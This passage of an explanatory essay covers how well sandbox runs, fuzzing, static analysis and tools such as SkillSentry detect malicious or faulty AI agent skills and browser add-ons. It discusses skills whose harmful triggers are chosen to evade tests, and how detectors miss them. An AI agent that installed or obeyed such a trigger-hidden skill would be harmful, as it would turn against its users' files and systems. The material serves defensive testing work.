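Miss rates differ widely between the two studies that allow an estimate. The full detector built by Truong-Le and colleagues missed 15% of the malicious skills in their test. Liu and colleagues missed between 33% and 96% of the malicious skills among their candidates, depending on what the dormant triggers were. The longer runs and extra evidence in Truong-Le's smaller study may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from how each group decided which skills were malicious. Many of the skills in the smaller study had shown harm in an earlier sandbox test, while Liu's estimate depends on skills whose runs were inconclusive.

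Running skills was more clearly useful for deciding which suspicions to take seriously. In both studies, it greatly reduced the number of harmless skills that people would have had to investigate or that the detector would have flagged as malicious. This is unsurprising, because a log that shows a calculator skill giving an outsider control of the computer is hard to explain innocently.

To measure the miss rate properly, researchers would need a random sample of all skills, including those whose files look innocent. They would also need a way to identify malicious skills without relying on the test they were evaluating. They could read every file in full, set up the conditions that would trigger anything suspicious, and see whether harm followed. This would be slow, and the result would apply only to the versions they examined.

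Even then, a miss rate that counted only malicious skills would leave out accidents, such as the overwritten March report. Pandey and colleagues did look for risks in honestly written skills, but a single run in a new sandbox would not have revealed the risk of overwriting that report.

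## How much do many clean runs tell us?

The sandbox studies tested thousands of skills, so they ran each one only a few times. Someone testing a single extension can run it hundreds of times. If every run is clean, simple statistics gives an upper limit on how often the extension is likely to do harm, but only if the test meets demanding conditions.

### The rule of three

Suppose an extension does harm in a fixed share p of its runs, and the outcome of one run doesn't affect another. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To see how high p could plausibly be, the tester finds the value that would make such a clean record unlikely, with a probability of only 5%:

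(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

This value is the 95% upper bound. If the extension did harm more often than that, a tester would get n clean runs less than 5% of the time. Once n is above about 30, the bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm |
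|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | one in a million |

After 300 clean runs of the report skill, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.99% by the exact formula and 3/300, or 1%, by the rule of three. The skill could still fail on one report in a hundred, so someone who makes 250 reports a year might see two or three failures.

To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester needs just under 3 million clean runs, which would take 5.7 years at a minute each. (Hamlet and Taylor's figure of 4.6 million was for 99% confidence.) That rate is low for one person, but if 10,000 people each make one report a day, there will be a failure about every 100 days.

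The sandbox studies used so few runs that the bound is very weak. After five clean runs, the most in Liu and colleagues' study, the bound is 45%. After one clean run, which is all that Pandey and colleagues gave most listings, it is 95%. Such tests can find harmful skills among thousands, but they can't show that any one skill has a low rate of harm.

Drug researchers use the same rule when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless. It advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long, which are good questions to ask about an extension too.

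### A bound from 140 skills

The formula also works for a sample of skills if the tester counts skills instead of runs. Pandey and colleagues' reviewers found no missed threats in their random sample of 140 listings labelled benign, so the upper bound on the share of missed threats among listings with that label is 2.1%.

That bound covers the 5,971 listings that received a benign label, out of the 6,309 in the study. The result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 125 missed threats (2.1% of 5,971). The reviewers looked only for malicious intent, so the bound doesn't cover accidental harm. They also read these listings without running them, so the bound isn't a rate of harm per run.

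The bound doesn't extend to whole marketplaces either. The sample left out the most and least popular skills, and one publisher supplied 266 of the listings. The bound still holds for the 5,971 because the 140 were chosen at random. But one publisher's skills tend to resemble each other, so they are a poor guide to other publishers' skills.

The result also depends on the reviewers' judgement. The lead reviewer rechecked every suspected threat and rejected two that had looked plausible. One was code that seemed to identify the user's device but only generated a random identifier. The other was a script that granted itself administrator privileges it already had. Both decisions seem reasonable, but if both were wrong, the count would be two threats in 140, and the bound would rise to 4.4%.

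### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to a user only if the test runs resemble real use and are independent, the extension stays the same, and the oracle detects harm.

The runs must resemble real use because p is a rate for one particular mix of inputs, external states and histories. If the tester's spreadsheets are mostly short and the users' are mostly long, the bound applies to mostly short ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one setting to another.

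Runs are not independent when they share a condition that affects the result. Suppose the report skill always does harm on one computer in ten, because of how that computer is set up. If the tester does all 300 runs on the same computer, there is a 90% chance that every run will be clean. The formula gives a chance of about two in 100 trillion, because it assumes that each run used a different, randomly chosen computer. The 300 runs give no more evidence than a single run about anything that depends on the computer.

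The bound also holds only if the extension and its surroundings stay the same. Clean runs of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 gave no bound for version 1.0.16. If the rate changes gradually with use, the tester has to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even more testing (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*).

If the oracle misses some harmful runs, the bound must be divided by the fraction it detects. If it detects only half, 300 runs with no alarm give a bound of 2% instead of 1%. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, the runs give no bound for that kind.

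### When somebody chose the trigger

An attacker who expects a test can choose a trigger that occurs in real use but not in the test, as Volkswagen did. The test runs then don't resemble real use, so even 3 million clean runs bound the rate of harm only in the sandbox. The independence assumption also fails, because all the runs share the sandbox feature that the attacker relied on. The other two assumptions fail only if the attacker also plans to change the extension later or to disguise the harm as something the oracle accepts.

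Drawing the test runs from real use would not fully solve this problem, because the bound applies to the average over all users. Suppose the trigger is the name of one company, which accounts for one use in 10 million. A test of 3 million randomly chosen uses would have a 74% chance of including none from that company, even though the extension would cause harm every time the company used it. An attacker may also be able to supply the trigger, for example by sending the victim a spreadsheet that contains it, in which case its frequency in ordinary spreadsheets does not matter.

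The rule of three suits accidental bugs better because they aren't aimed at anyone, but the errors they cause can still be extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one computer would almost certainly never see such a fault, but 5,000 users running the program continuously would together see an error from it about once a year.

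### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10<sup>9</sup>) hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

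Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs that had become more reliable as programmers fixed them, and assumed that the trend would continue. On that assumption, finding just the last fault that had to be fixed before a program met the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

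Testing is more practical for software that people use rarely and testers can run quickly. For a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, Butler and Finelli calculated an expected testing time of 1.32 years. Many extensions are used about that often. Testing a skill that takes a minute per run would take 600 times as long, about 790 years, but 800 machines could finish in about a year. A company could therefore gather strong statistical evidence that a simple extension is unlikely to cause accidents, if it could also produce that many realistic tests and judge the results correctly.

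Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what somebody with no earlier opinion about a program should expect after seeing it run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure. They derived this formula:

probability of another t hours without failure = t<sub>0</sub> ÷ (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure. An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can conclude more, but most of that confidence comes from what they knew before the test. In one of the paper's examples, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million has to more or less believe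 from the start that the program will run for a million hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also clarified that what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. Other writers had commonly misread them as setting a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

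They also gave more weight to the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program has no faults at all. Careful design and proof are evidence that a program is free of faults, which is a different claim from its failing less than once in some number of hours. A small program may well have no faults even though no feasible test could establish a failure rate of one in a billion.

Nobody seems to have found a way around the amount of testing required. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but not at a level low enough for aircraft in practice. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for the most critical systems, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability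 is hard to demonstrate this way. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses claiming accidents are extremely improbable have often been wrong.

### Estimating what the tests have not yet reached

The rule of three uses only the number of clean runs. A tester also knows what happened in those runs, which helps estimate how much behaviour the tests haven't reached. Suppose the report skill makes an ordinary report in 60 of 100 runs, skips blank cells in 25, and rejects an empty sheet in 10. In each of the other five, it does something the tester sees only once, such as splitting a long table across two pages.

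The Good-Turing estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs:

5 ÷ 100 = 5%

This is the estimated chance that the next run will show a behaviour the tester hasn't seen before. We can see why by setting aside one of the 100 runs and treating it as the next one. It would show something new only if its behaviour appeared in none of the other 99, which is true of five runs. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

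The computer scientist Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies a method for estimating undiscovered species to fuzzing, treating each part or path of a program as a species and each test as a chance to discover one. If no test has revealed a fault, the next one can do so only by showing something new, so the chance of discovering anything new is an upper limit on the remaining risk. In one fuzzing run with no crash, the estimated chance fell from 7 in a million per input after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. At the later rate, a fuzzer that tries 1,000 inputs a second would still find something new about every 21 minutes.

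When inputs are chosen at random, the rule of three often gives a smaller upper limit on the rate of harm than Good-Turing does. For the report skill's 100 clean runs, the limits are about 3% and 5%. But with Good-Turing, the tester can judge whether further tests are likely to reach anything new. It also shows when testing has barely started. After one run, everything the tester has seen has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 100%.

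Researchers have since found that the usual estimate can be too high or too low. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, showed that it can be far too high because it counts pieces of code, and one run can reach many new pieces together. In their example, four pieces had been seen only once after 99 runs, which gave an estimate of 4%. The hundredth run entered a rarely used part of the program and raised the number of such pieces to 1,021. The estimate became 1,021%, which is impossible for a probability. Their correction counts the runs that contain at least one such piece, which gives 3%.

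In tests on eight real programs, the corrected method's typical error was one fifth of the old method's. It was still unreliable for some programs, such as Libpcap, where its average error was nearly five times the value it was estimating. Another estimator, from *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024), had less bias than Good-Turing on every distribution in the paper's comparison.

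Overestimating the remaining risk wastes testing time, but underestimating it makes a program look safer than it is. Underestimates can occur with fuzzers that use coverage to choose their next inputs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, explained that such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a given fault as it builds on the results of earlier inputs, so estimates based on its past record are too low. They proposed estimators that allow for this.

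Estimates of how much of a program any input could reach also tend to be too low. Some researchers think these estimates become reliable once the number of pieces of code seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) propose an experiment to test this in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) also proposes testing such estimates, using artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

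Even a perfect estimate would leave two gaps. First, harm doesn't always involve new code. The report skill saves a document with the same line of script whether or not it overwrites an old one, so a tester who counts lines of code would see nothing new when the March report disappeared. Second, the estimate describes what the tester's own method is likely to find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines the remaining risk as the chance that an attacker with similar or fewer resources, and a fuzzer no better than the tester's, finds something the tester missed. That definition doesn't cover an attacker who planted the trigger and so doesn't have to search for it.

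### How likely is a skill that passed to be harmful?

A user deciding whether to install a skill may care less about how often it causes harm than about whether it is harmful at all. The user can't judge this from a test result without a prior, which is a starting estimate of how common harmful skills are.

Assume that 5% of skills are harmful. This figure is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement. Suppose also that a test catches 85% of harmful skills and passes 92% of benign ones, roughly as Truong-Le and colleagues' full detector did. Out of 10,000 skills, 500 are harmful and 9,500 are benign. The test passes 75 of the harmful skills and 8,740 of the benign ones, so the chance that a skill that passed is harmful is:

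75 ÷ (75 + 8,740) ≈ 0.9%

Passing the test has cut the chance of harm from 5% to about 0.9%, but the result depends heavily on the prior. Pandey and colleagues' scanner flagged 5.4% of listings as possible threats, while Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% of skills as malicious. A pass lowers a prior of 0.16% to about 0.026%, and a prior of 20% to 3.9%.

Now suppose that the 5% of harmful skills all have a kind of harm that the test can't trigger. They look just like benign skills during the test, so it passes 92% of them too, or 460 of the 500. The chance that a skill that passed is harmful is then:

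460 ÷ (460 + 8,740) = 5%

For this kind of harm, the user learns nothing from the test result. The same thing happens when a tester runs one skill many times. In the following table, the prior is again 5%, the oracle makes no mistakes, and all 300 runs are clean.

| How often a harmful skill would do harm in the sandbox | Chance that the skill is harmful after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | 0.26% |
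| 1 run in 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 1 run in a million | 5.0% |
| Never | 5.0% |

A real collection of harmful skills would probably include both kinds. Suppose the test could trigger the harm in 400 of the 500 harmful skills but not in the other 100. After one test, 1.7% of the skills that passed are harmful. Among skills that also pass a second, equally good test whose mistakes are independent of the first's, the figure falls to about 1.2%. Further tests would bring it close to 1% but no lower, because they would remove the 400 but flag the other 100 no more often than harmless skills.

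Errors in two tests are also unlikely to be independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of the same program each received a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Sandbox tests have a similar weakness, since two testers who start with an empty output folder will both miss the fault that overwrites the March report.

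## Can fuzzing or targeted tests find the hidden behaviour?

Repeating tests that miss the same cases is of little use, so testers look for inputs and conditions that are more likely to reveal harm. They can use the program's response to each input to choose the next one, or read the code for possible triggers and test those.

### Fuzzing with feedback

The inputs that a fuzzer generates may be malformed, according to Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*. The simplest fuzzers generate them at random and learn nothing from the results. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, and works in a loop:

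1. Choose a saved input and make a small random change to it.
2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the program reached new code, save the changed input.
4. Start again.

Suppose the report skill's script has a routine for an old spreadsheet format, and a bug in that routine deletes rows. The script enters the routine only if the first eight bytes of the file match a fixed code. It checks the bytes one at a time and stops at the first mismatch. Each byte has 256 possible values, so trying every combination of the eight bytes would take about 585,000 years at a million tries a second.

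A coverage-guided fuzzer can find the bytes one by one. Suppose it starts with a 100-byte file and, on each try, changes one randomly chosen byte to a random value. The chance of putting the right value in the first byte is 1 in 25,600 (100 × 256). When that happens, the script goes on to check the second byte, which no earlier file had made it do. The fuzzer therefore saves this file and makes its next changes to it. Finding all eight bytes takes on average:

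8 × 25,600 = 204,800 tries

That takes about a fifth of a second at the same speed. A real fuzzer would take longer because it also spends time on other saved files, but it would still be vastly faster than blind guessing.

The advantage disappears if the script reads the eight bytes as a single number and compares it with the code in one step. A file with seven correct bytes then takes the same path through the script as a file with none, so the fuzzer does not save it. Some fuzzers reduce this problem by also recording the values the program compares, which lets them treat a partial match as progress.

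Running each of the 204,800 tries through an agent would take 142 days at one minute per run, so it makes more sense to fuzz the script directly. Fuzzing a skill's written instructions is harder still. A language model performs much the same calculations whatever text it reads, so code coverage hardly changes when a request comes closer to a trigger.

### Solving for the trigger

Symbolic execution can often get past an exact comparison. Instead of running the script on a particular number, a tool treats the number as an unknown, x, and records what must be true of x for the script to take each branch. In the earlier example, the script deleted rows if a cell contained the number that marked the end of the data. The condition for reaching the deletion is then a simple equation:

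x = the end-of-data number

A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, can solve this almost instantly instead of in 585,000 years, because it gets the answer from the code. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme, Cadar and colleagues, 2020) describes this technique as the basis of white-box fuzzing, which systematically works through the interesting paths in a program.

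The main difficulty is the number of paths. A script that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has about a billion paths, and a loop over the rows of a spreadsheet can add more with every row. Some conditions are also too hard for a solver. The tool can treat the exchange-rate website's reply as another unknown and work out which replies would cause harm, but it can't analyse a program that a server has not sent yet.

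### Reaching a line without making it fail

A test can run a faulty line of code without revealing the fault. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video. Automated testing tools had reached the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains the bug. In H.264, a common video format, each frame consists of one or more slices, and each slice consists of small blocks of pixels. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. It fills unused entries with 65,535 to mean "no slice". This normally works because real videos have only a handful of slices per frame. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero,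 the last one is slice 65,535. FFmpeg then treats an unused entry as part of that slice, writes data outside the proper area of memory, and crashes.

An ordinary video can therefore run the faulty line many times without a failure. A high-definition frame has about 8,160 blocks, so if the line ran once per block, 25 seconds of video would run it five million times. That count does not measure how many different situations the tests covered. The line already counted as covered after the first video that reached it, so running it again added nothing to the fuzzer's line coverage.

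AFL, a popular coverage-guided fuzzer, saves inputs that reach new code and also inputs that take a known branch sufficiently more often than before. This could have led it towards frames with more slices, but a frame with a few thousand slices would still have worked normally. Symbolic execution would probably have struggled too, because it would have had to follow the program through 65,536 slices.

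The mistake in FFmpeg dates from 2003, and a change to the code in 2010 made it a security flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it since then. They did not consider it critical, because an attacker would struggle to do more with it than crash the program. FFmpeg's developers have fixed it.

The report skill's three-digit numbering has a similar fault. The line that saves the document runs for every report, but it overwrites an earlier report only after number 999. A tester could run every line of the script by creating a few reports, but would need to create hundreds more to trigger the failure.

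Fuzzers also need an oracle, which is usually whether the program crashes. Tools called sanitizers add checks that stop a program when it uses memory incorrectly. This makes the verdicts very reliable, and Carlini and colleagues had no false alarms when testing FFmpeg. But an extension can do harm without crashing or misusing memory. If the report skill overwrites the March report, the script still finishes normally. A fuzzer could trigger this repeatedly and report nothing, unless the tester had added a rule that the script must not change existing files.

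### Why new discoveries get more expensive

A tester who stops finding new bugs might add more computers. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, tested the effect of this using more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again, but that finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two.

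Fuzzers find the common bugs first. A bug triggered by one random input in a million takes about a million tries to find. If each subsequent bug is half as common as the one before, the second takes about two million tries, the third takes four million, and the eleventh takes about a billion.

Böhme and Falk give the example of a company whose fuzzing on 25,000 machines no longer finds bugs. The company then uses 100 times as many machines, or 2.5 million, for a month and finds five more bugs. After it fixes those, an attacker using 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, should expect to find at most five more in a month.

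Böhme and Falk estimated the results for millions of machines by treating a longer run on one machine as a shorter run on many. These estimates are optimistic in assuming that the machines could share everything they learned without overhead. Their rule also depends on the program having many bugs, some much rarer than others. If only one bug remained and the chance of finding it was small, doubling the number of machines would roughly double that chance.

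Results varied by program. In a 45-minute test of Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines would have covered no more code than eight. In libxml2, coverage grew more slowly at first, then rose suddenly as the simulated number of machines increased. A fuzzer that has nearly stopped making discoveries may therefore still have a large part of the program to explore. This is also a problem for estimates of the remaining risk, because they extrapolate from past discoveries.

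The rule applies to a fuzzer whose method stays the same. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their findings, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs could reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude. One method may often find a bug that another rarely finds, as the eight-byte example shows.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI models supplied a very different method in 2026. In the tests that Carlini and colleagues describe, the AI model Mythos Preview read a program's source code, formed ideas about what might be wrong, and ran the program to check them. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000, and the model found several other important flaws besides the one with the slices. Another 1,000 attempts, on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. There the model found a 27-year-old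 bug that let an attacker crash a computer remotely, along with several dozen other problems.

The researchers also ran models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. They made one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters these programs, and graded the worst crash on a five-step severity scale. Two slightly older models each produced about 250 to 275 crashes on the lowest two steps. Mythos Preview produced 595 such crashes, and on ten fully patched programs it reached the top step, which means it had complete control of what the program did next.

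Fuzzers had already tested these projects heavily, so it had become practical to find many flaws that were extremely hard to find by fuzzing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic later scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported over 6,000 potential flaws. Anthropic also reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic sells the model, but patches and crashes are much better evidence than a company's opinion of its own product.

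Böhme and Falk's rule may still hold for each method separately. A model might find the flaws that are easy for it and then slow down, as a fuzzer does. The published results give the total cost of a campaign, not the cost of each further discovery, so they don't show how quickly a model's costs rise. Carlini and colleagues note that the attempt that found the main OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which attempt would find it.

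This method is most useful for testing an extension because the model can read the code before choosing a test. It could notice that the report skill's script uses three-digit numbering and test report 1,000 first. But a search that finds nothing is still weak evidence of safety. People and fuzzers had searched FFmpeg for years without finding its flaw, and a later model may similarly find what an earlier one missed.

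### Giving an extension what it looks for

Long before agent skills existed, *Hulk* (Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues, 2014) tested 48,332 Chrome add-ons. Many add-ons act only when a web page contains something particular, such as a password field. Hulk therefore used web pages called "HoneyPages", which created whatever an add-on looked for. If the add-on looked for a frame that might hold an advertisement, the page created one and Hulk recorded what the add-on did with it.

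Other add-ons respond to the address of a page. Hulk called the functions these add-ons had registered for web requests, using the addresses of the million most popular websites. This took less than ten seconds per add-on on average, because Hulk imitated the requests instead of loading the sites.

Hulk labelled 130 add-ons malicious, 4,712 suspicious and 43,490 benign. The malicious behaviour included stealing passwords, recording keystrokes and preventing the user from uninstalling the add-on. The suspicious group included add-ons that tried to contact a website that no longer existed. The site might have supplied more code, so Kapravelos and colleagues did not treat the lack of further activity as a sign of safety.

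A benign label meant only that Hulk had detected nothing suspicious. Kapravelos and colleagues state that their verdicts depended on triggering the malicious activity. They also report that Hulk did not vary its time or location and had trouble with pages that required an account. HoneyPages could supply an item that an add-on looked for, but not always the extra properties the add-on required.

Voice assistants needed another kind of test. *SkillExplorer* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studied 30,801 add-ons for smart speakers, 28,904 for Amazon's assistant and 1,897 for Google's. (Amazon calls its add-ons "skills", but they are different from agent skills.) SkillExplorer identified each add-on's questions and generated suitable spoken-language replies so that the conversation could continue.

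It found 1,141 add-ons that asked for private information without following the marketplaces' rules, and 68 that kept listening after the user had told them to stop. A tester who ended each run with the stop command would have missed all 68, even if the conversation up to then had been realistic.

### Searching the code for suspicious conditions

HoneyPages respond to what an add-on looks for while it runs. A tester can also search the code for conditions before running it. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) did this for Android apps to find logic bombs, which are harmful code that runs only under particular circumstances.

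Dangerous operations alone don't identify a logic bomb, so TriggerScope also examined the conditions that controlled them. It used static analysis, which doesn't require testers to wait for a trigger date or guess the right input.

But ordinary software also contains many unusual conditions. A calendar app may need to check for 29 February, and the report skill checks the age of every draft before deleting it. A tool that flags all such checks raises too many false alarms, but limiting it to the strangest ones means it will miss harmful triggers that look normal.

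Researchers who later rebuilt TriggerScope as open-source software found this trade-off hard to avoid. To get close to a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, they had to filter the results aggressively or consider only a short list of sensitive operations. Either choice considerably increased the number of logic bombs the tool missed. TriggerScope's original developers said they saw no significant problem with the new version's design, so a faulty rebuild is not the most likely explanation. More recent work, such as *Improving Logic Bomb Identification in Android Apps via Context Aware Anomaly Detection*, tries to account for the context in which a condition appears.

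### A targeted test with four runs

*SkillSentry* combines the two approaches for agent skills. It reads a skill's files to predict what might go wrong, sets up the conditions for the problem, and runs the skill to check whether it occurs.

The process begins with a "capability contract", the paper's term for a list of what the skill needs to do for its advertised task. For the report skill, this would include reading the chosen spreadsheet and saving a document. A skill can't extend the contract by requesting more permissions than its task requires.

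A language model then searches the instructions, scripts and other files for behaviour that might go beyond the contract. In the report skill's script, it might find the rule that deletes drafts more than 90 days old. It writes a test plan that gives the possible trigger, the expected action, why the action would exceed the contract, and what evidence would show that it happened. A separate review discards any plan that the files don't support.

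Next, SkillSentry prepares two versions of the sandbox. One contains only what the task needs. The other is the same except for the smallest addition that might trigger the suspected behaviour, which serves as a decoy. Here the decoy would be a four-month-old draft. SkillSentry gives an agent the same task in both versions, with and without the skill. If the suspicion is correct, the four runs should look like this:

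| | No old draft | Old draft present |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the skill | Makes the report | Makes the report and leaves the draft |
| Agent with the skill | Makes the report | Makes the report and deletes the draft |

The runs without the skill are needed because an agent might tidy up old drafts on its own. The runs without the decoy show what the skill does anyway. In this example, only the combination of skill and draft leads to a deletion, so there is good reason to blame the skill. If the test reveals another condition, such as a minimum number of drafts, SkillSentry can add more drafts and try again.

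Before SkillSentry flags a skill because of a difference between the runs, it checks that the action was completed, for example by confirming that the draft is gone, and that something in the skill's files explains the action. Finally, it checks whether the advertised task required the action, as a password manager's task requires reading passwords.

The paper describes a real skill that was described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the relevant folder and gave no confirmation, and the skill deleted them anyway. Another skill was described as a read-only dashboard but had an optional setup script that let every user of the computer change a shared folder. An ordinary request might never have run that script, just as the agent never ran the unmentioned setup scripts that Pandey and colleagues found. Either skill could be the work of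 a careless author, so a search for malicious intent might miss the problem that comparing its behaviour with a contract reveals.

SkillSentry has three possible verdicts: "unsafe", "no verified violation" and "unresolved". It returns "unresolved" when it could not run a test that its plan required. Suppose the old drafts disappear only if the user has a particular printer, which the sandbox can't imitate. Many sandbox tests would record a clean run. SkillSentry would more usefully report that it found a suspicious behaviour but could not test it.

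### How well it works

The researchers tested SkillSentry on three standard collections of skills. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it wrongly flagged.

| Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench | 99.50% | No harmless skills to test |
| SkillTrustBench | 96.12% | 4.15% |
| MalSkillBench | 94.74% | 2.33% |

These are good results, especially the low false-positive rates. On SkillTrustBench, a version of Cisco's scanner that uses a language model caught slightly more of the harmful skills (97.03%) than SkillSentry did, but it also flagged 53.68% of the harmless ones. On MalSkillBench, however, SkillSentry was not clearly better than a language model that read the files without running them. That model caught 98.73% of the harmful skills and wrongly flagged 3.88% of the harmless ones.

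At its error rates, SkillSentry would still raise about 2,300 to 4,100 false alarms on a registry the size of the one Liu and colleagues studied. It is also slower than scanning files, taking about two minutes per skill on SkillTrustBench.

The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Running the skills without first reading the files for clues caught only 2%, 8% and 4% of the harmful skills on the three benchmarks. Reading the files without running the skills caught 78%, 80% and 84%. These percentages fit samples of 50, 25 and 25 harmful skills, so the unguided runs probably caught four out of 100. The full system's scores seem to come from larger samples, so exact comparisons are unwise, but the difference between the full system and the unguided runs is too large to be explained by sample size.

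The low score on MalSkillBench is surprising, because most of its malicious skills had already produced evidence of the attack in a sandbox test. But that test also counted refusals as evidence, while SkillSentry requires a completed action, and the tasks may have differed too. Sandbox tests can evidently give very different results for the same kind of skill, depending on what the tester asks the agent to do and what the oracle accepts as evidence.

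### Why a high recall does not cover unknown triggers

These scores don't show that SkillSentry misses at most about 5% of all harmful skills, because a benchmark can count a skill as harmful only if somebody has already recognised the harm. A skill with a trigger that nobody has found is either missing from the benchmark or labelled harmless, in which case passing it counts as a success.

Suppose a registry has 100 harmful skills like those in the benchmarks and another 100 whose triggers SkillSentry can't recognise. SkillSentry catches about 95 of the first group and none of the second, so its recall on this registry is about 48%. Its benchmark score stays at 95% however many skills of the second kind the registry contains.

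Such triggers could escape because the language model writes a test plan only for lines it flags as suspicious. It could easily miss the line that saves the report skill's document, since saving a document is what the skill should do. Unless a test plan covers the case where a file with the same name already exists, SkillSentry will not put one in the folder. The verdict will then be "no verified violation" rather than "unresolved", which applies only to tests that SkillSentry planned but could not complete.

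The paper doesn't state how many skills were unresolved, or whether it counted them as caught or missed, which affects how a user should read the recall figures. A system that often leaves skills unresolved may be very useful, but somebody still has to decide what to do with them.

SkillSentry's recall ranged from 76% to 100% on harmful skills disguised with other researchers' methods. It normally used the same language model to design the tests and judge the results. With a different model for each job, the average score fell from about 94% to 74%. The two models may have disagreed about what a skill's advertised task allowed. If so, part of the higher score came from one model interpreting the task the same way in both jobs.

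Even if recall held for every harmful extension, it would not limit the damage from the ones missed, because recall counts each extension once, however many people use it. *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) reports a detection rate of 96.5% for malicious Chrome extensions. Google detected 9,523 of them over three years and removed half within 25 minutes of their creation. Fewer than 100 escaped immediate detection, but those had more time to gain users. One extension that Hulk caught replacing advertisements already had 1.8 million users.

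## How does a repeatable test differ from a proof?

Someone who doubts a clean result can repeat the test or ask another team to. If the results agree, the test is dependable, but the extension may still do harm in cases that nobody has tried. To establish that a claim holds in every case, somebody has to try them all or prove a statement that covers them.

| What somebody does | What success establishes |
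|---|---|
| Repeats their own test | The result was not a fluke of one run |
| Reproduces another team's test | The result does not depend on that team's equipment or mistakes |
| Tries every case in a finite range | The claim holds throughout that range |
| Proves a statement | The statement holds in every case it covers, even if there are infinitely many |

Exhaustive tests and proofs also have limits, because each assumes a model, which is a simplified description of the program and its surroundings. If a real computer differs from the model, the conclusion may not hold on that computer.

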